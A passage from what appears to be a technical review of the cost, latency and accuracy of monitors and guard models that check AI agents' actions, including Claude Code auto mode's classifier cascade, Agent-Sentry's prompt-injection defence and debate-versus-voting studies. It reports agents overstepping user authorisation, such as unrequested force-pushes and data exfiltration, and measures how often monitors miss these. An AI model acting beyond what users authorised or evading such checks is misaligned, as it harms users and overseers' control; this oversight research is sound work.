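For the 50-step task, caching changes the bill more than the number of stages does. At the full input price, the plain agent's 862,500 tokens cost $6.90. Of those tokens, 833,000 are repeats, which cost 17 cents with caching. The other 29,500 are new and cost about 30 cents, assuming the 25% surcharge that Anthropic listed in October 2025 for storing text for five minutes. The four-stage pipeline's input would cost $33 without caching and about $2 with a separate cache for each stage.

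Once the history is cached, output becomes a large part of the cost. If the plain agent writes 200 tokens per step, its output is about 1% of the task's tokens but nearly half the price. A token total therefore understates the cost of a stage that writes a long critique.

Caching also reduces the computation needed for review when the base model reviews its own work. A model can reuse only its own cache, and only if the new prompt begins with the same text, so the review instructions have to come after the shared history. A different model is less likely to repeat the base model's mistakes, but it has to process each new part of the history itself.

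More calls do not always cost more money, because models differ in price. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) describes a panel of models that judges written reasoning. The panel made 10.9 times as many calls as a single judge and used 7.6 times as many tokens. It would still cost less than the single judge if its members' average price per token were below about an eighth of the single judge's.

JevAct reports large price differences between judges doing the same job. Its own judge is a "decision model", which reads a prompt and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers without writing any text. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the 27-billion-parameter version cost an estimated $0.0017 per airline task, compared with $0.0027 for an ordinary model of the same size and $0.0231 for GPT-4.1 as judge. These figures exclude the agent's own calls. The success rate was between 63% and 72% with every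 judge tested, and the most expensive judge did not have the highest rate.

JevAct also has a setup step in which Claude Opus 4.6 turns the company's policy into code and yes/no questions, 86 of them for the six airline tools that change data. This happens before any customer arrives and isn't repeated for each decision, so it adds little per customer in a busy service.

### Delay

If stages run one after another, their times add up. If several reviewers can judge the same proposal at once, the user waits only for the slowest of them:

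sequential delay = t₀ + t₁ + t₂ + t₃,
parallel delay = t₀ + max(t₁, t₂, t₃),

where *t₀* is the time the base model needs to propose an action and the others are the reviewers' times. Suppose the proposal takes 4 seconds and three reviewers take 1.5, 2 and 3 seconds. The sequential pipeline takes 10.5 seconds and the parallel one 7, for the same calls, tokens and money.

Stages can run in parallel only if they don't depend on each other's output. In the branch-deletion example, one call could predict the consequences while another checks the plan against principles, but a critic that uses the prediction has to wait for it. *Reasoning Jury* combines parallel and sequential stages. The panel's first judgements are fast because they run in parallel, and a single call can then consolidate them. Alternatively, the members can argue in turn, but this is slow and the number of turns isn't known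 in advance.

Developers can also pay directly for speed. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price per token.

### Measured costs

Four recent papers give timings for checks that run before an agent acts. Their settings differ, so the numbers are not a ranking.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (*StepGuard*, 2026) trained a small model to judge whether each tool call is safe. The model explains its reasoning in four to seven sentences before giving a verdict. They timed it as it checked every tool call in AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks in which outsiders try to plant instructions for the agent.

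The guard model in *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) chooses between executing an action, asking the user and refusing. It also writes a reason and, where needed, a question for the user. Chen and colleagues timed it on 277 steps by an agent running GPT-5.5. For comparison, they ran Llama Guard 3 8B, an older safety classifier that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", on the same type of graphics processor.

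Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, looked for tool calls that cannot work because they refer to a missing file, package or function. Their program identifies which of these a proposed command assumes exist and checks for them in the agent's workspace. They compared it with three large language models acting as judges (Qwen3.7 Plus, Kimi K3 and Codex 5.6 Sol) on 2,508 actions by programming agents.

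*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six guardrails on a simulated household robot. It measured the time each guardrail added to a whole episode of harmless work, excluding the robot's planning and movement.

| Check | Measured per | Added delay | Tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace probe, no model | Action | 0.0015 s (median) | 0 | Shan and colleagues |
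| Llama Guard 3 8B, label only | Action | 0.15 s | 3 written | Chen and colleagues |
| StepGuard, rationale and verdict | Action | 0.60 s | 195.5 written | Zheng and colleagues |
| Safety Sentry, decision and reason | Action | 1.57 s | 78 written | Chen and colleagues |
| Large models as judges | Action | 14.5 to 17.7 s (median) | 1,900 to 19,200 read and written | Shan and colleagues |
| AgentSpec, fixed rules | Episode | 0.00 s | Not reported | Wang and colleagues |
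| Fine-tuned classifiers | Episode | 0.12 to 0.60 s | Not reported | Wang and colleagues |
| RoboGuard, rules that a model adapts to each scene | Episode | 7.59 s | Not reported | Wang and colleagues |
| MADRA, debate | Episode | 9.72 s | Not reported | Wang and colleagues |
| RoboSafe, reasoning about every action | Episode | 22.81 s | Not reported | Wang and colleagues |

The token counts for StepGuard, Safety Sentry and Llama Guard exclude input tokens, so they can't be compared with the totals for the large judges.

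### Why the figures differ by orders of magnitude

The largest gap is between checks that call a model and checks that don't. Looking up whether a file exists, for example, takes about a millisecond. The label "rule-based" doesn't reliably show whether a check calls a model. Wang and colleagues apply it to AgentSpec, RoboGuard and RoboSafe, but only AgentSpec relies on simple matching. RoboGuard uses a language model to adapt its rules to each scene, and RoboSafe uses one to reason about every movement.

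When a check calls a model, the time it takes depends heavily on the length of the output, because a model processes its prompt largely in parallel but writes its answer one token at a time. Llama Guard has twice as many parameters as Safety Sentry but was ten times as fast, because it wrote 3 tokens and Safety Sentry wrote 78. The difference is about 0.02 seconds per additional token. Safety Sentry recovers some of this time by putting its decision before the written reason, so the software can read the decision while the model is still writing.

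Hardware and serving software also have a large effect on delay. StepGuard and Safety Sentry both have about 4 billion parameters, but StepGuard wrote two and a half times as many tokens in well under half the time, or 3 milliseconds per token compared with Safety Sentry's 20. A developer who ran either design on different machines could get a very different delay.

The large judges in the StateMirror comparison were general-purpose models that Shan and colleagues called over the internet. Token counts don't explain their delays, because Codex used about ten times as many tokens per action as the other two yet had the shortest median delay.

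Medians also understate the total delay in a long task, because that total depends on the mean. The judges' mean delays ranged from 15.9 to 25.9 seconds, so checking 50 actions in sequence would add 13 to 22 minutes. The workspace probe averaged 63 milliseconds, about 40 times its median, because a few checks took several seconds.

The times also vary partly because they cover different amounts of work. StepGuard takes 0.60 seconds per check. It averages 4.22 checks per AgentDojo task, for a total of 2.53 seconds and about 825 output tokens. RoboSafe's 22.81 seconds covers every action in an episode.

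### Overhead as a share of the task

StepGuard took up 7.24% of total task time, while Safety Sentry added 42% to each step of its agent. Part of the difference comes from the speed of the agents. A GPT-5.5 step in the Safety Sentry test took 3.75 seconds, while the AgentDojo tasks used to test StepGuard took about 8 seconds per inspected call. StepGuard's 0.60-second check would have added 16% to each step of the faster agent. The rest of the difference is due to Safety Sentry's longer check, which takes 1.57 seconds.

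Timing whole tasks distorts the measurement in a different way, because a veto can end a task early. Wang and colleagues found that the robot with one of the fine-tuned classifiers took 0.96 times as long on harmless episodes as it did with no guardrail. The time fell because the classifier wrongly stopped some episodes early.

Measuring time per completed task avoids this problem. RoboSafe made episodes 4.45 times as long on average. It also blocked 91% of harmless instructions, and the share of tasks completed fell from 64.8% to 11.3%. The robot therefore spent roughly 25 times as long per completed task as it did without a guardrail.

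Early vetoes save work when they are correct. When Llama Guard's vision model read the instruction before planning began, it stopped harmful requests under attack after 2% to 6% of the time the unguarded robot would have spent on them. When it read the finished plan instead, it stopped them after 30% to 88% of that time, because the robot had already done the planning.

### Checks that pay for themselves

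A check that blocks a mistake also saves the steps and tokens the mistake would have used up. Shan and colleagues examined 120,801 tool calls from a programming agent, mostly in failed runs, and found that 7.9% referred to something that did not exist or broke a tool's rules. When the agent recovered from such an error, recovery took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens.

Connecting the probe to a live agent on 79 tasks known to involve these errors cut running time by 15.8% and token use by 11.8%, and the agent solved tasks at about the same rate. On tasks without such errors, the probe would save less but add almost no overhead.

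A large model would be unlikely to save tokens in the same way. Recovery took about 35,000 tokens on average. If every invalid call required that many, the errors would add about 2,800 tokens per tool call. The three judges detected roughly half of the invalid calls, which would save 1,400 tokens per call, but even the judge that used the fewest tokens needed 1,900 per verdict. Its false alarms would add further work.

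Running the judge less often reduces its overhead. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) consulted its judge on only 3.1% of actions, which cut the judge's delay from 2.4 seconds per run to 0.073 seconds. Even a judge that never saves tokens could be justified if it prevents mistakes the agent can't undo. Retrying a command with the correct file name only uses more tokens, but deleting a colleague's unmerged branch may destroy days of work.

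## Checking cheaply first and reasoning only when an action is flagged

A pipeline that reasons about every action does most of its reasoning about harmless ones. A cascade first runs a check that uses little compute, then reasons only about the actions that check flags. Claude Code's auto mode is a useful example because Anthropic published its error rates with and without the reasoning step.

### How auto mode decides what to review

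As Anthropic described it in March 2026, auto mode lets two groups of actions run without review. The first is actions that can't change anything, such as reading files or searching text, plus any actions the user has allowed through narrow permissions. The second is edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo through version control. A classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

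Auto mode suspends permission rules that would defeat this arrangement, such as one that allows any Python script, which would let the agent do almost anything. Edits that skipped review can also be reviewed later. For example, if the agent writes a script into the project folder and then tries to run it, the classifier judges what the script does.

The software called the classifier, Claude Sonnet 4.6, once or twice per action. In the first call, which served as a filter, the model answered yes or no in a single token, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it didn't flag the action, the action ran. If it did, the software sent the same prompt again with only the last instruction changed, and the model reasoned step by step before giving the final verdict.

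Both classifier calls see the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to allow an action, and instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page don't reach it. The classifier missed more risky actions in a test set when Anthropic put the omitted text back. When Anthropic instead removed the user's messages too, the classifier missed fewer risky actions than it did with them, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

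In later versions, the default classifier is Claude Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers review actions as part of the agent's own model requests, which removes the separate classifier calls.

### The expected cost

Let *c₁* be the cost of the filter, *c₂* the cost of the reasoning stage and *p* the share of actions the filter flags. Every reviewed action costs *c₁*, and a share *p* of them costs *c₂* more, so the expected cost per reviewed action is

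c₁ + p·c₂.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the filter had a false-positive rate of 8.5%. Dangerous actions are rare in ordinary traffic, so *p*, the fraction of actions flagged, is close to 0.085. If the reasoning stage uses ten times as much compute as the filter, the cascade uses 1 + 0.085 × 10 = 1.85 times the filter's compute, compared with 10 times for reasoning about every action, a saving of 81.5%. A smaller filter would save more, but even one that used no compute would leave 8.5% of the compute needed to reason about every action.

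*StepShield* (2026) describes a cascade in which free text-matching rules classify 74.2% of an agent's steps without a model call. A model judge checks the other 25.8% at $0.0003 each, so monitoring 1,000 steps costs about 8 cents, compared with 30 cents if the judge checked them all. When rogue steps increased from 1% to 20% of the total, the share sent to the judge rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%, so an operator could predict the bill without knowing how often the agent misbehaves.

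The ten-to-one price ratio is too high for auto mode, because both calls read the same transcript. Suppose the transcript has 10,000 tokens, 500 of them new since the last check, and the reasoning stage writes 300. Suppose also that prices have the same ratios as Claude Fable 5.2's, where an output token costs five times as much as an input token and a cached token costs a fortieth as much. The filter then costs as much as about 740 input tokens, and the reasoning stage, which reads the whole transcript from the cache, costs as much as 1,750. The cascade averages about 890 per action, 60% less than the roughly 2,240 it would cost to reason about every action in a single call.

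If every new check had to reread the transcript, the cascade would cost about 10,150, only 12% less than the 11,500 for the single reasoning call. The cascade saves time more reliably than money, because the classifier writes only one token for most actions.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed dangers

Anthropic also measured missed dangers on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside the company.

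| Version | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions let through (52 real cases) | Data leaks let through (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cut mistaken blocks by about 95% and raised the share of missed overeager actions by about ten percentage points. The direction of both changes follows from the design. Let *f₁* and *m₁* be the filter's false-positive and false-negative rates, and suppose the reasoning stage clears a share *a* of the mistaken flags and a share *b* of the correct ones. The rates for the whole cascade are then

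f = f₁(1 − a) and m = m₁ + (1 − m₁)b.

The reasoning stage reviews only actions that the filter flags, so it can't correct the filter's misses. It can reduce false alarms only by clearing flags, and each correct flag it clears becomes a new miss. The published figures imply that it cleared 95% of the mistaken flags, 11% of the correct flags on overeager actions and 4% of the correct flags on data leaks.

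Whether the reasoning stage is worth adding depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much harm they do. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 reviewed actions are dangerous. Adding the stage prevents about 809 mistaken blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. Since a mistaken block usually leads to one retry, the filter alone would be better only if a missed dangerous action did more harm than about 780 retries. Deleting a production database could easily do that much harm, unlike discarding a scratch file.

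The filter alone would also interrupt people often. Auto mode escalates to a person after 20 blocks in a session, which would happen after about 235 harmless actions at a false-positive rate of 8.5%, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%.

The 17% figure is imprecise because it corresponds to only 9 misses out of 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of cases (three misses would be 5.8% and four 7.7%), and Anthropic doesn't explain the discrepancy. The interval around the 5.7% for synthetic leaks is much narrower, at 4.4% to 7.3%, but those cases were designed by people and may not resemble what agents do unprompted.

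The 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the filter on them, so its 6.6% is probably better than it would be on new cases. Tests that Anthropic published in August 2026 found a miss rate of 11%, but they used a later version and different commands.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but got the user's consent wrong. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. The classifier accepted something that looked like approval without checking whether it covered the action. More reasoning may make this error more likely, because it gives the model more chances to produce a justification for the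 action. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt, but the drawbacks of every change outweighed its benefits.

### Which cases deserve a second look

Auto mode escalates every action that its filter would block. Other cascades escalate the cases in which the first check is least certain, but this may help little if the second reviewer also often gets those cases wrong. Suppose the first check is unsure about 100 actions and would judge 60 of them correctly. Escalating them corrects a net 30 verdicts if the second reviewer judges 90 correctly, but only a net two if it judges 62 correctly.

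Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, train a small model to predict how much the expensive reviewer would improve each verdict. They then use held-out data to set an escalation threshold that limits either the cost or the error rate with a stated probability. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) studies cascades of increasingly capable models and finds that the advantage of escalating by confidence score over escalating at random depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, both for the current model and for the models further down. A score that mostly identifies questions too hard for every model is of little use for deciding when to escalate.

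### Agent-Sentry

*Agent-Sentry* defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Its checks depend heavily on where the details of an action came from. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, for example, the account number could come from the user's message or from a file that an outsider wrote.

A small conventional classifier first reads 17 features, such as the source of each detail and the order of earlier tool calls, and estimates the probability that the action is malicious. The software allows the action if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it if the probability is 0.66 or higher. It checks actions in between against a list of values used in earlier legitimate runs, and can allow an action at this stage if its details come from trusted sources. A language model judges the remaining actions by comparing them with the user's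 request.

The classifier settled 96.1% of actions and the list settled 0.8%, which left 3.1% for the judge. The first two checks take only milliseconds, so the delay per run falls from 2.40 seconds to 0.073 seconds.

| Reviewer | Judge's share of actions | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 100% | 98.0% | 95.4% |
| Learned classifier, list, judge | 3.1% | 96.4% | 96.8% |
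| Hand-built rules, list, judge | 31.0% | 89.3% | 95.3% |

Unlike auto mode's filter, the learned classifier can block an action by itself, so the judge never reviews actions that the classifier confidently but wrongly allows or blocks. The full pipeline did about as well as the judge alone, with slightly more mistaken blocks, slightly fewer missed attacks, and about 3% of the judge's delay. The judge's results depend heavily on its prompt. With an untuned prompt, the same model allowed 82.0% of harmless runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks.

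The small number of judge calls depends on how closely new tasks resemble the classifier's training tasks. Even within the main test, a shopping agent needed the judge for 15.0% of its actions, because product details normally come from web pages that the system doesn't trust. When the developers applied the trained classifier to two existing benchmarks, the pipeline allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs. Those benchmarks' tasks often require the agent to take every detail from a file, which looks like an injection to the classifier. Adding the benchmark tasks to the training data raised the figure only to 69.1%, since there were only 126 harmless runs to learn from. The hand-built rules need fewer examples and reached 87.1%.

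All of these tests replayed recorded runs, so they don't show whether an agent finishes its task after a mistaken block.

### Small decision models as judges

A pipeline can also save money by using a cheaper judge. *Think Before You Act* compares three sizes of Kev, the decision model in JevAct, with ordinary language models doing the same job. Kev answers every question about a proposal in one pass, and the gate treats an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less.

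The table shows the average share of simulated airline tasks completed across three runs of 50 tasks, and the estimated cost of the judge. Every row except the first used the same code checks.

| Judge | Success, GPT-4.1 as agent | Judge cost per task | Success, Claude Haiku 4.5 as agent | Judge cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 53.3% | None | 55.3% | None |
| Kev, 0.8 billion parameters | 66.0% | $0.0003 | 68.7% | $0.0003 |
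| Kev, 9 billion | 63.3% | $0.0008 | 68.0% | $0.0006 |
| Kev, 27 billion | 72.0% | $0.0017 | 68.0% | $0.0015 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 68.0% | $0.0027 | 64.7% | $0.0020 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.0% | $0.0040 | 64.7% | $0.0037 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | $0.0156 | 65.3% | $0.0127 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.3% | $0.0231 | 66.0% | $0.0195 |

Every gate did better than no gate, by 9 to 19 points. The differences between judges are much less certain. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the gate using the largest Kev scored 65.3% in another set of three runs, instead of 72.0%. That difference is nearly as large as the one between the best and worst judges in the table.

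A separate test suggests that the smallest judge added little. The developers replayed 260 recorded airline proposals, 101 of them incorrect, at the gate's normal threshold. The largest Kev flagged 32 of the incorrect proposals and 2 of the 159 correct ones, while the smallest flagged none. A gate with the smallest judge still raised success by about 13 points, so most of that gain probably came from the code checks, which use no model. This agrees with the earlier test in which code checks alone raised success from 50% to 68%.

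A better judge would still miss many errors, because the gate's questions check whether a proposal follows the airline's policy. Of the 101 incorrect proposals, 42 violated none of the rules in those questions; the agent had instead misread what the customer wanted. Some of the smaller judges' weakness comes from the threshold, which the developers set for the largest judge. On short inputs, raising the threshold from 5% to 10% increased the number of errors the 9-billion-parameter judge caught from 8 to 16, with no false alarms.

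In a simulated telephone company, JevAct also stops an agent from giving up before it has tried the required repairs. Average success rose from 25.7% to 49.7% with GPT-4.1 as the agent and from 59.4% to 93.6% with Claude Opus 4.6. With the gate, GPT-4.1 used 28% more input tokens per task, partly because it kept working on problems it would otherwise have abandoned. The extra 36,700 tokens cost about 7 cents at list price, far more than the judge cost on the airline tasks. When the developers used a different model as the customer, the gain disappeared. The share of tasks solved in all three runs changed by −1.8 points, with a 95% interval from −7.9 to +4.4.

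### Fixed checks without a model

In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) tested how well fixed rules work on their own. Their agent, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, answered questions that require four linked facts from a set of 20 paragraphs. Short programs checked each answer, for example that it was not empty or an error message, and that it named a person or organisation if the question asked "who". The agent tried again when an answer was rejected, and declined to answer after a fixed number of rejections.

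| Version | Runs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 10 | 0 |
| With a planner | 10 | 0 |
| With fixed checks | 10 | 8 |
| With fixed checks and a planner | 10 | 1 |
| With fixed checks, a planner and model judges | 7 | 4 |

The sample was only five questions. With fixed checks, the second pass reproduced the first exactly, so 8 out of 10 means four questions answered twice. Afoud and Wu report the same exact repetition for the version with a planner, but two identical passes would give an even total, and its total was 1. The plain agent failed in an unusual way, by searching until it reached a step limit or the provider cut it off.

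The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checks either, because the checked versions also included loop controls. One of these blocked identical repeat searches, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that it alone might have prevented the endless searching. The checks needed no model calls and led to eight of the nine corrections, though each retry still used the model. The agent averaged 11.8 steps with checks and 12.0, its limit, without them.

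Planning made the checked agent much less accurate. Across all versions with checks, one of the 12 runs that carried out a plan was correct, compared with 12 of the 15 runs without a plan. Dividing a 12-step budget among four subtasks left about three steps for each, too few to recover from a failed search. Early mistakes also spread to later subtasks. In one run, the second subtask returned the wrong person, which led the third to return James Cook. Each answer passed because it had the right type and appeared in the paragraphs. The system also checked the plan's form, but it did not check whether the answers fitted together.

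The model that judged plans didn't help. It rejected all five plans it checked because they couldn't guarantee what a search would return, which no plan could do. The agent then worked without a plan, which accounts for the four correct answers in the last row. The model that judged answers usefully caught one error, an answer containing only a placeholder, which Afoud and Wu could then detect with three lines of code. Developers could reduce a cascade's model calls over time by turning each error that the judge repeatedly finds into a fixed rule.

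### Stopping when the answer is reliable enough

A pipeline that deliberates in rounds can save model calls by stopping early. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three different models debate multiple-choice questions for up to four rounds. After each round, the software either acts on the current answer or continues. If the answer is still too uncertain after round four, the software defers to a person.

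To decide, the software summarises the debate in two numbers, the average probability the models give to their leading answer and its margin over the runner-up. It then finds the *k* most similar moments in past debates whose correct answers it knows. If a share *q* of those *k* leading answers were right, the lower bound on the current answer's reliability is

L = q − b − √(ln(TM/δ) / 2k),

where *b* allows for differences between the past cases and the current one, *T* is the maximum number of rounds, *M* is the number of values of *k* the software tries, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The software uses whichever *k* gives the highest bound and acts once L reaches 1 − α.

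The user sets a budget β for the probability of acting on a wrong answer, which has three parts:

β = δ + α + ε.

Here α is the error that remains when the bound holds, and ε allows for information lost by reducing a debate to two numbers. The guarantee requires *b* and ε to be large enough, which the method can test but not prove.

The statistical margin sets a minimum for the budget of wrong actions. In the experiments, *T* was 4, *M* was 3, δ was 0.03 and *k* was at most 512, so the square-root term was at least 0.076. Even if all 512 similar cases had been correct, L could not exceed 0.924. With ε at 0.02, the system could never act under a budget below about 13%. An operator who wanted at most 5% wrong actions would need far more past cases.

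| Question set | Error if the system always acts after round four | Budget for wrong actions | Share acted on | Accuracy when acting | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 96.4% | 1.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 97.1% | 2.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 93.9% | 2.2 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 88.9% | 3.5 |

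On BIG-Bench Hard, early stopping used about 5 calls per question. Applying the same rule only after round four used 12 calls, with the same accuracy on the same share of questions.

The guarantee was too loose to be very useful. On every question set, the budget allowed more wrong actions than the system would have made by acting on all of its final answers. The actual rate of wrong actions was much lower, between 2% and 5% of questions, because the method acted mostly when its answers were right. But a plain confidence threshold, tuned for each set to act equally often, came within half a point of its accuracy. Wang and colleagues argue that their method's advantage is that an operator can set a budget in advance instead of searching for a threshold on each task.

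Deferral also takes a person's time, which a count of model calls leaves out. On LogiQA, the system ran all four rounds on 72% of the questions and then passed them to a person.

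## Group deliberation compared with independent votes at the same cost

Stopping a debate early saves model calls, but judging whether the debate was useful requires comparing it with a simpler method that uses the same number of calls. The simplest is to ask the same models the same question independently and take the most common answer. Researchers have mostly made this comparison on questions with a known right answer, not on agents carrying out tasks. Voting usually did at least as well as debate. The clearest results in favour of debate come from safety tests.

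### The two procedures

A majority vote needs enough randomness for the answers to differ, and all its calls can run at once because none reads another's output.

A debate also starts with each agent answering alone, and it usually ends with a majority vote after the rounds of discussion. Comparing a debate with a single answer therefore measures the combined effect of discussion and voting.

Voting makes the model's most likely answer even more likely to be chosen. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. A majority of three independent answers is right 64.8% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 73.3% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right 26.7% of the time. With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes, but it has to be more likely than any other answer.

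### Why discussion may leave the average belief unchanged

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that the vote does nearly all the work in a debate. In their mathematical model, each agent holds a weight α for every possible answer. The probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. (Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these weights, then draws its answer from those probabilities.) After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent, itself included, that gave that answer:

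αₜ(k) = αₜ₋₁(k) + cₜ(k),

where cₜ(k) is the number of agents that gave answer *k*. The agent's belief *p* in the right answer is the right answer's share of the total weight.

Suppose three identical agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each agent's belief in the right answer is 60%. Each agent answers, then reads all three answers.

| Right answers among the three | Probability | New weights (right, wrong) | New belief |
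|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6, 2 | 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5, 3 | 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4, 4 | 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3, 5 | 37.5% |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 60%. Belief rises more often than it falls, but the falls are larger. The same happens with any number of agents. If the total weight is *A* and the agent reads *n* answers, the expected new belief is

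(Ap + np) / (A + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's money during a series of fair bets.

In this example, discussion slightly lowers the accuracy of the group's vote, from 64.8% to 64.2%. All three agents have read the same answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together in the next round.

### What the argument assumes

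The theorem's main assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons given for them, so a correct proof influences an agent exactly as much as a wrong guess. Supporters of debate would reject this because they believe good arguments persuade more than bad ones. Only experiments can establish whether arguments make a difference.

The result also requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. This holds when identical agents all read one another or when a single agent rereads only its own answers, but it can fail when each agent reads only some of the others. For debates between different models, Choi and colleagues prove only that the group's pooled belief stays the same on average, and the proof requires that all the agents read one another and start with the same total weight.

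Their measurements support the theory in part. On four of seven question sets, the average accuracy of five Qwen2.5-7B agents changed by about a percentage point or less between rounds one and five, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. On arithmetic, single agents answered 81.4% of the problems correctly, while the debating agents averaged 54.0% after round one. If round one means the first round of discussion, as it does elsewhere in the paper, accuracy dropped sharply at the first exchange. If sound arguments had been more persuasive than unsound ones, accuracy should have risen.

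### Debates against votes

Choi and colleagues compared a vote over five opening answers with three forms of debate, each lasting two, three or five rounds. The vote did better than the debates in the table, using 5 calls where they used 15. Ferreira and colleagues compared nine-call debates with nine independent answers across 23 open-weight models, with 100 questions per task.

| Test | Source | One answer | Debate | Vote |
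|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven question sets, Qwen2.5-7B | Choi and colleagues | 72.1% | 73.8% (best version) | 76.9% |
| Seven question sets, Llama-3.1-8B | Choi and colleagues | 62.0% | 69.9% (best version) | 72.4% |
| Arithmetic, 23 models | Ferreira and colleagues | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K, 23 models | Ferreira and colleagues | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU (academic subjects), 23 models | Ferreira and colleagues | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
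| CommonsenseQA, 23 models | Ferreira and colleagues | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

In the Ferreira tests, debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points wherever the models had room to improve. Voting over nine independent answers gave the same gain, and on CommonsenseQA it scored 2.3 points higher than debate. Debate used more tokens, so a comparison with equal token use would have favoured voting further.

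The averages from Choi and colleagues depend heavily on one task, arithmetic, on which Qwen scored 99% by voting and 76% by debating. Without that task, Qwen averages about 73% with either method, while Llama still scores 2.3 points higher by voting. With three GPT-4 agents on four of the question sets, one round of debate scored within a point of voting on each.

The longest debates did beat voting, by 54.0% to 49.7%, when Llama had to choose which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. This task resembles a conscience check more than the others do, but random guessing would score 50% on it.

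*MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025) reports that debate scored higher than voting with the same number of model calls. Agents looked at a product's photograph and title and chose an attribute, such as the style of a neckline, from a fixed list. Two GPT-4o agents debating for five rounds scored 87.91%, compared with 86.69% for a vote over ten independent answers and 85.68% for a single answer. Debate's lead over voting is about 20 of 1,610 products.

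Most of that lead depends on how Huang and Caragea chose the debate score. Their 87.91% matches the score obtained by taking the best result for each of five product types from debates of two to five rounds. Picking the best number of rounds for each type requires knowing the correct answers. They also report 86.83% for a debate fixed at five rounds, although their figures by product type average 87.2%. With these five-round figures, the lead is between 2 and 8 products.

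Their result for a two-round debate is more favourable to deliberation. The debate scored 87.42% with only four calls and got about 12 more products right than the ten-call vote. Two rounds was the best of several debate lengths tested on the same products, so the gain might be smaller on new products. Adding debaters did not help, as five agents over two rounds scored 86.15% with ten calls, the same number as the vote.

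### Errors in scoring

Some earlier evidence for debate may come from software that misread the agents' answers. When Choi and colleagues scored GSM8K with an older method of extracting answers, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they told every agent to end with its answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%.

Ferreira and colleagues found an error that lowered debate's scores. Five of their models wrote such long reasoning that the debate transcript filled the context window, the maximum text a model can handle at once. The agents then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. Rerunning the affected tests with a larger window almost eliminated debate's 1.8-point deficit against voting.

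### Peer exchange and plain revision

Agents in a debate can revise their answers and read other agents' opinions. Bertalanič and Fortuna separated the effects of the two by comparing their ten-agent debates with two controls, which also ran for three rounds and ended in a vote. In the self-correction control, each agent reread only its own answer. In the noise control, each agent read its peers' reasoning about unrelated problems.

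They used GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers, and a selection of difficult MMLU questions.

| Model and question set | One answer | Debate | Noise | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
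| Qwen2.5-7B, hard MMLU | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hard MMLU | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, hard MMLU | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

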